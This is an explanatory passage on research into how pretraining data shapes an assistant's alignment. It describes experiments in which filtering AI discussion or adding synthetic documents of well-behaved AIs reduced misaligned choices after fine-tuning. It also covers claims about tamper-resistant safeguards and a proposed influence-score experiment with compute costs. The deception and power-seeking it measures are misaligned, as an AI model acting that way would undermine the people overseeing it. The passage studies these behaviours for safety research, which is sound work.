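The most direct evidence that pretraining shapes a finished assistant comes from experiments that don't use influence scores. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of a corpus, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding text had a much larger effect. The rate was only 9% for a model trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes situations and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of its training text.

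Each of these test questions was the basis for about 2,800 of the documents, so the model might have learned little more than the right answers. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on textbook questions that had no matching documents.

The fine-tuning that followed used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then 270,000 preference pairs. With both models instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text then made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen the extra documents. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before fine-tuning, but the two gaps are not quite comparable because the system prompt was added after fine-tuning.

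More of the gap may have survived fine-tuning than would in a commercial model, because the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. In the two-stage formula, fine-tuning had little effect on the behaviour because its data barely constrained it. Tice and colleagues cite the same mismatch to explain why the well-behaved model became slightly more misaligned in some settings after fine-tuning. Training on examples of AIs accepting oversight might have closed much of the gap.

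*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues that supplied the checkpoint for the unfiltered model, concludes that filtering pretraining data gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. Tampering here usually means further training to undo the safeguards. One would expect this resistance if later training elicits abilities more easily than it creates them. A disposition that has been filtered out might not stay away as reliably, because a few hundred examples of bad advice can be enough to bring out a harmful persona.

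In these experiments, researchers changed whole classes of documents that they had chosen by subject or written themselves. The results show that one kind of pretraining text can shape an assistant's choices after fine-tuning, but they don't show that influence scores would have ranked that text highly. A direct test would score each document in a corpus for its influence on a disposition, remove the highest-ranked documents, and repeat the pretraining and fine-tuning. For comparison, it would also need some models trained without a random selection of documents and others trained without the documents picked out by a simple subject filter.

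Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this test could be run with less compute by repeating only mid-training, roughly the last tenth of the base model's training. Adding the well-behaved examples only at that stage gave most of the benefit. Repeating the stage would take about 1,800 GPU-hours per model. Under the same assumptions as the earlier compute estimates, a gradient pass over its 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400 more. Four models, including one trained on unaltered data, would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours in total, less than half of what it took to pretrain one of these models from scratch.
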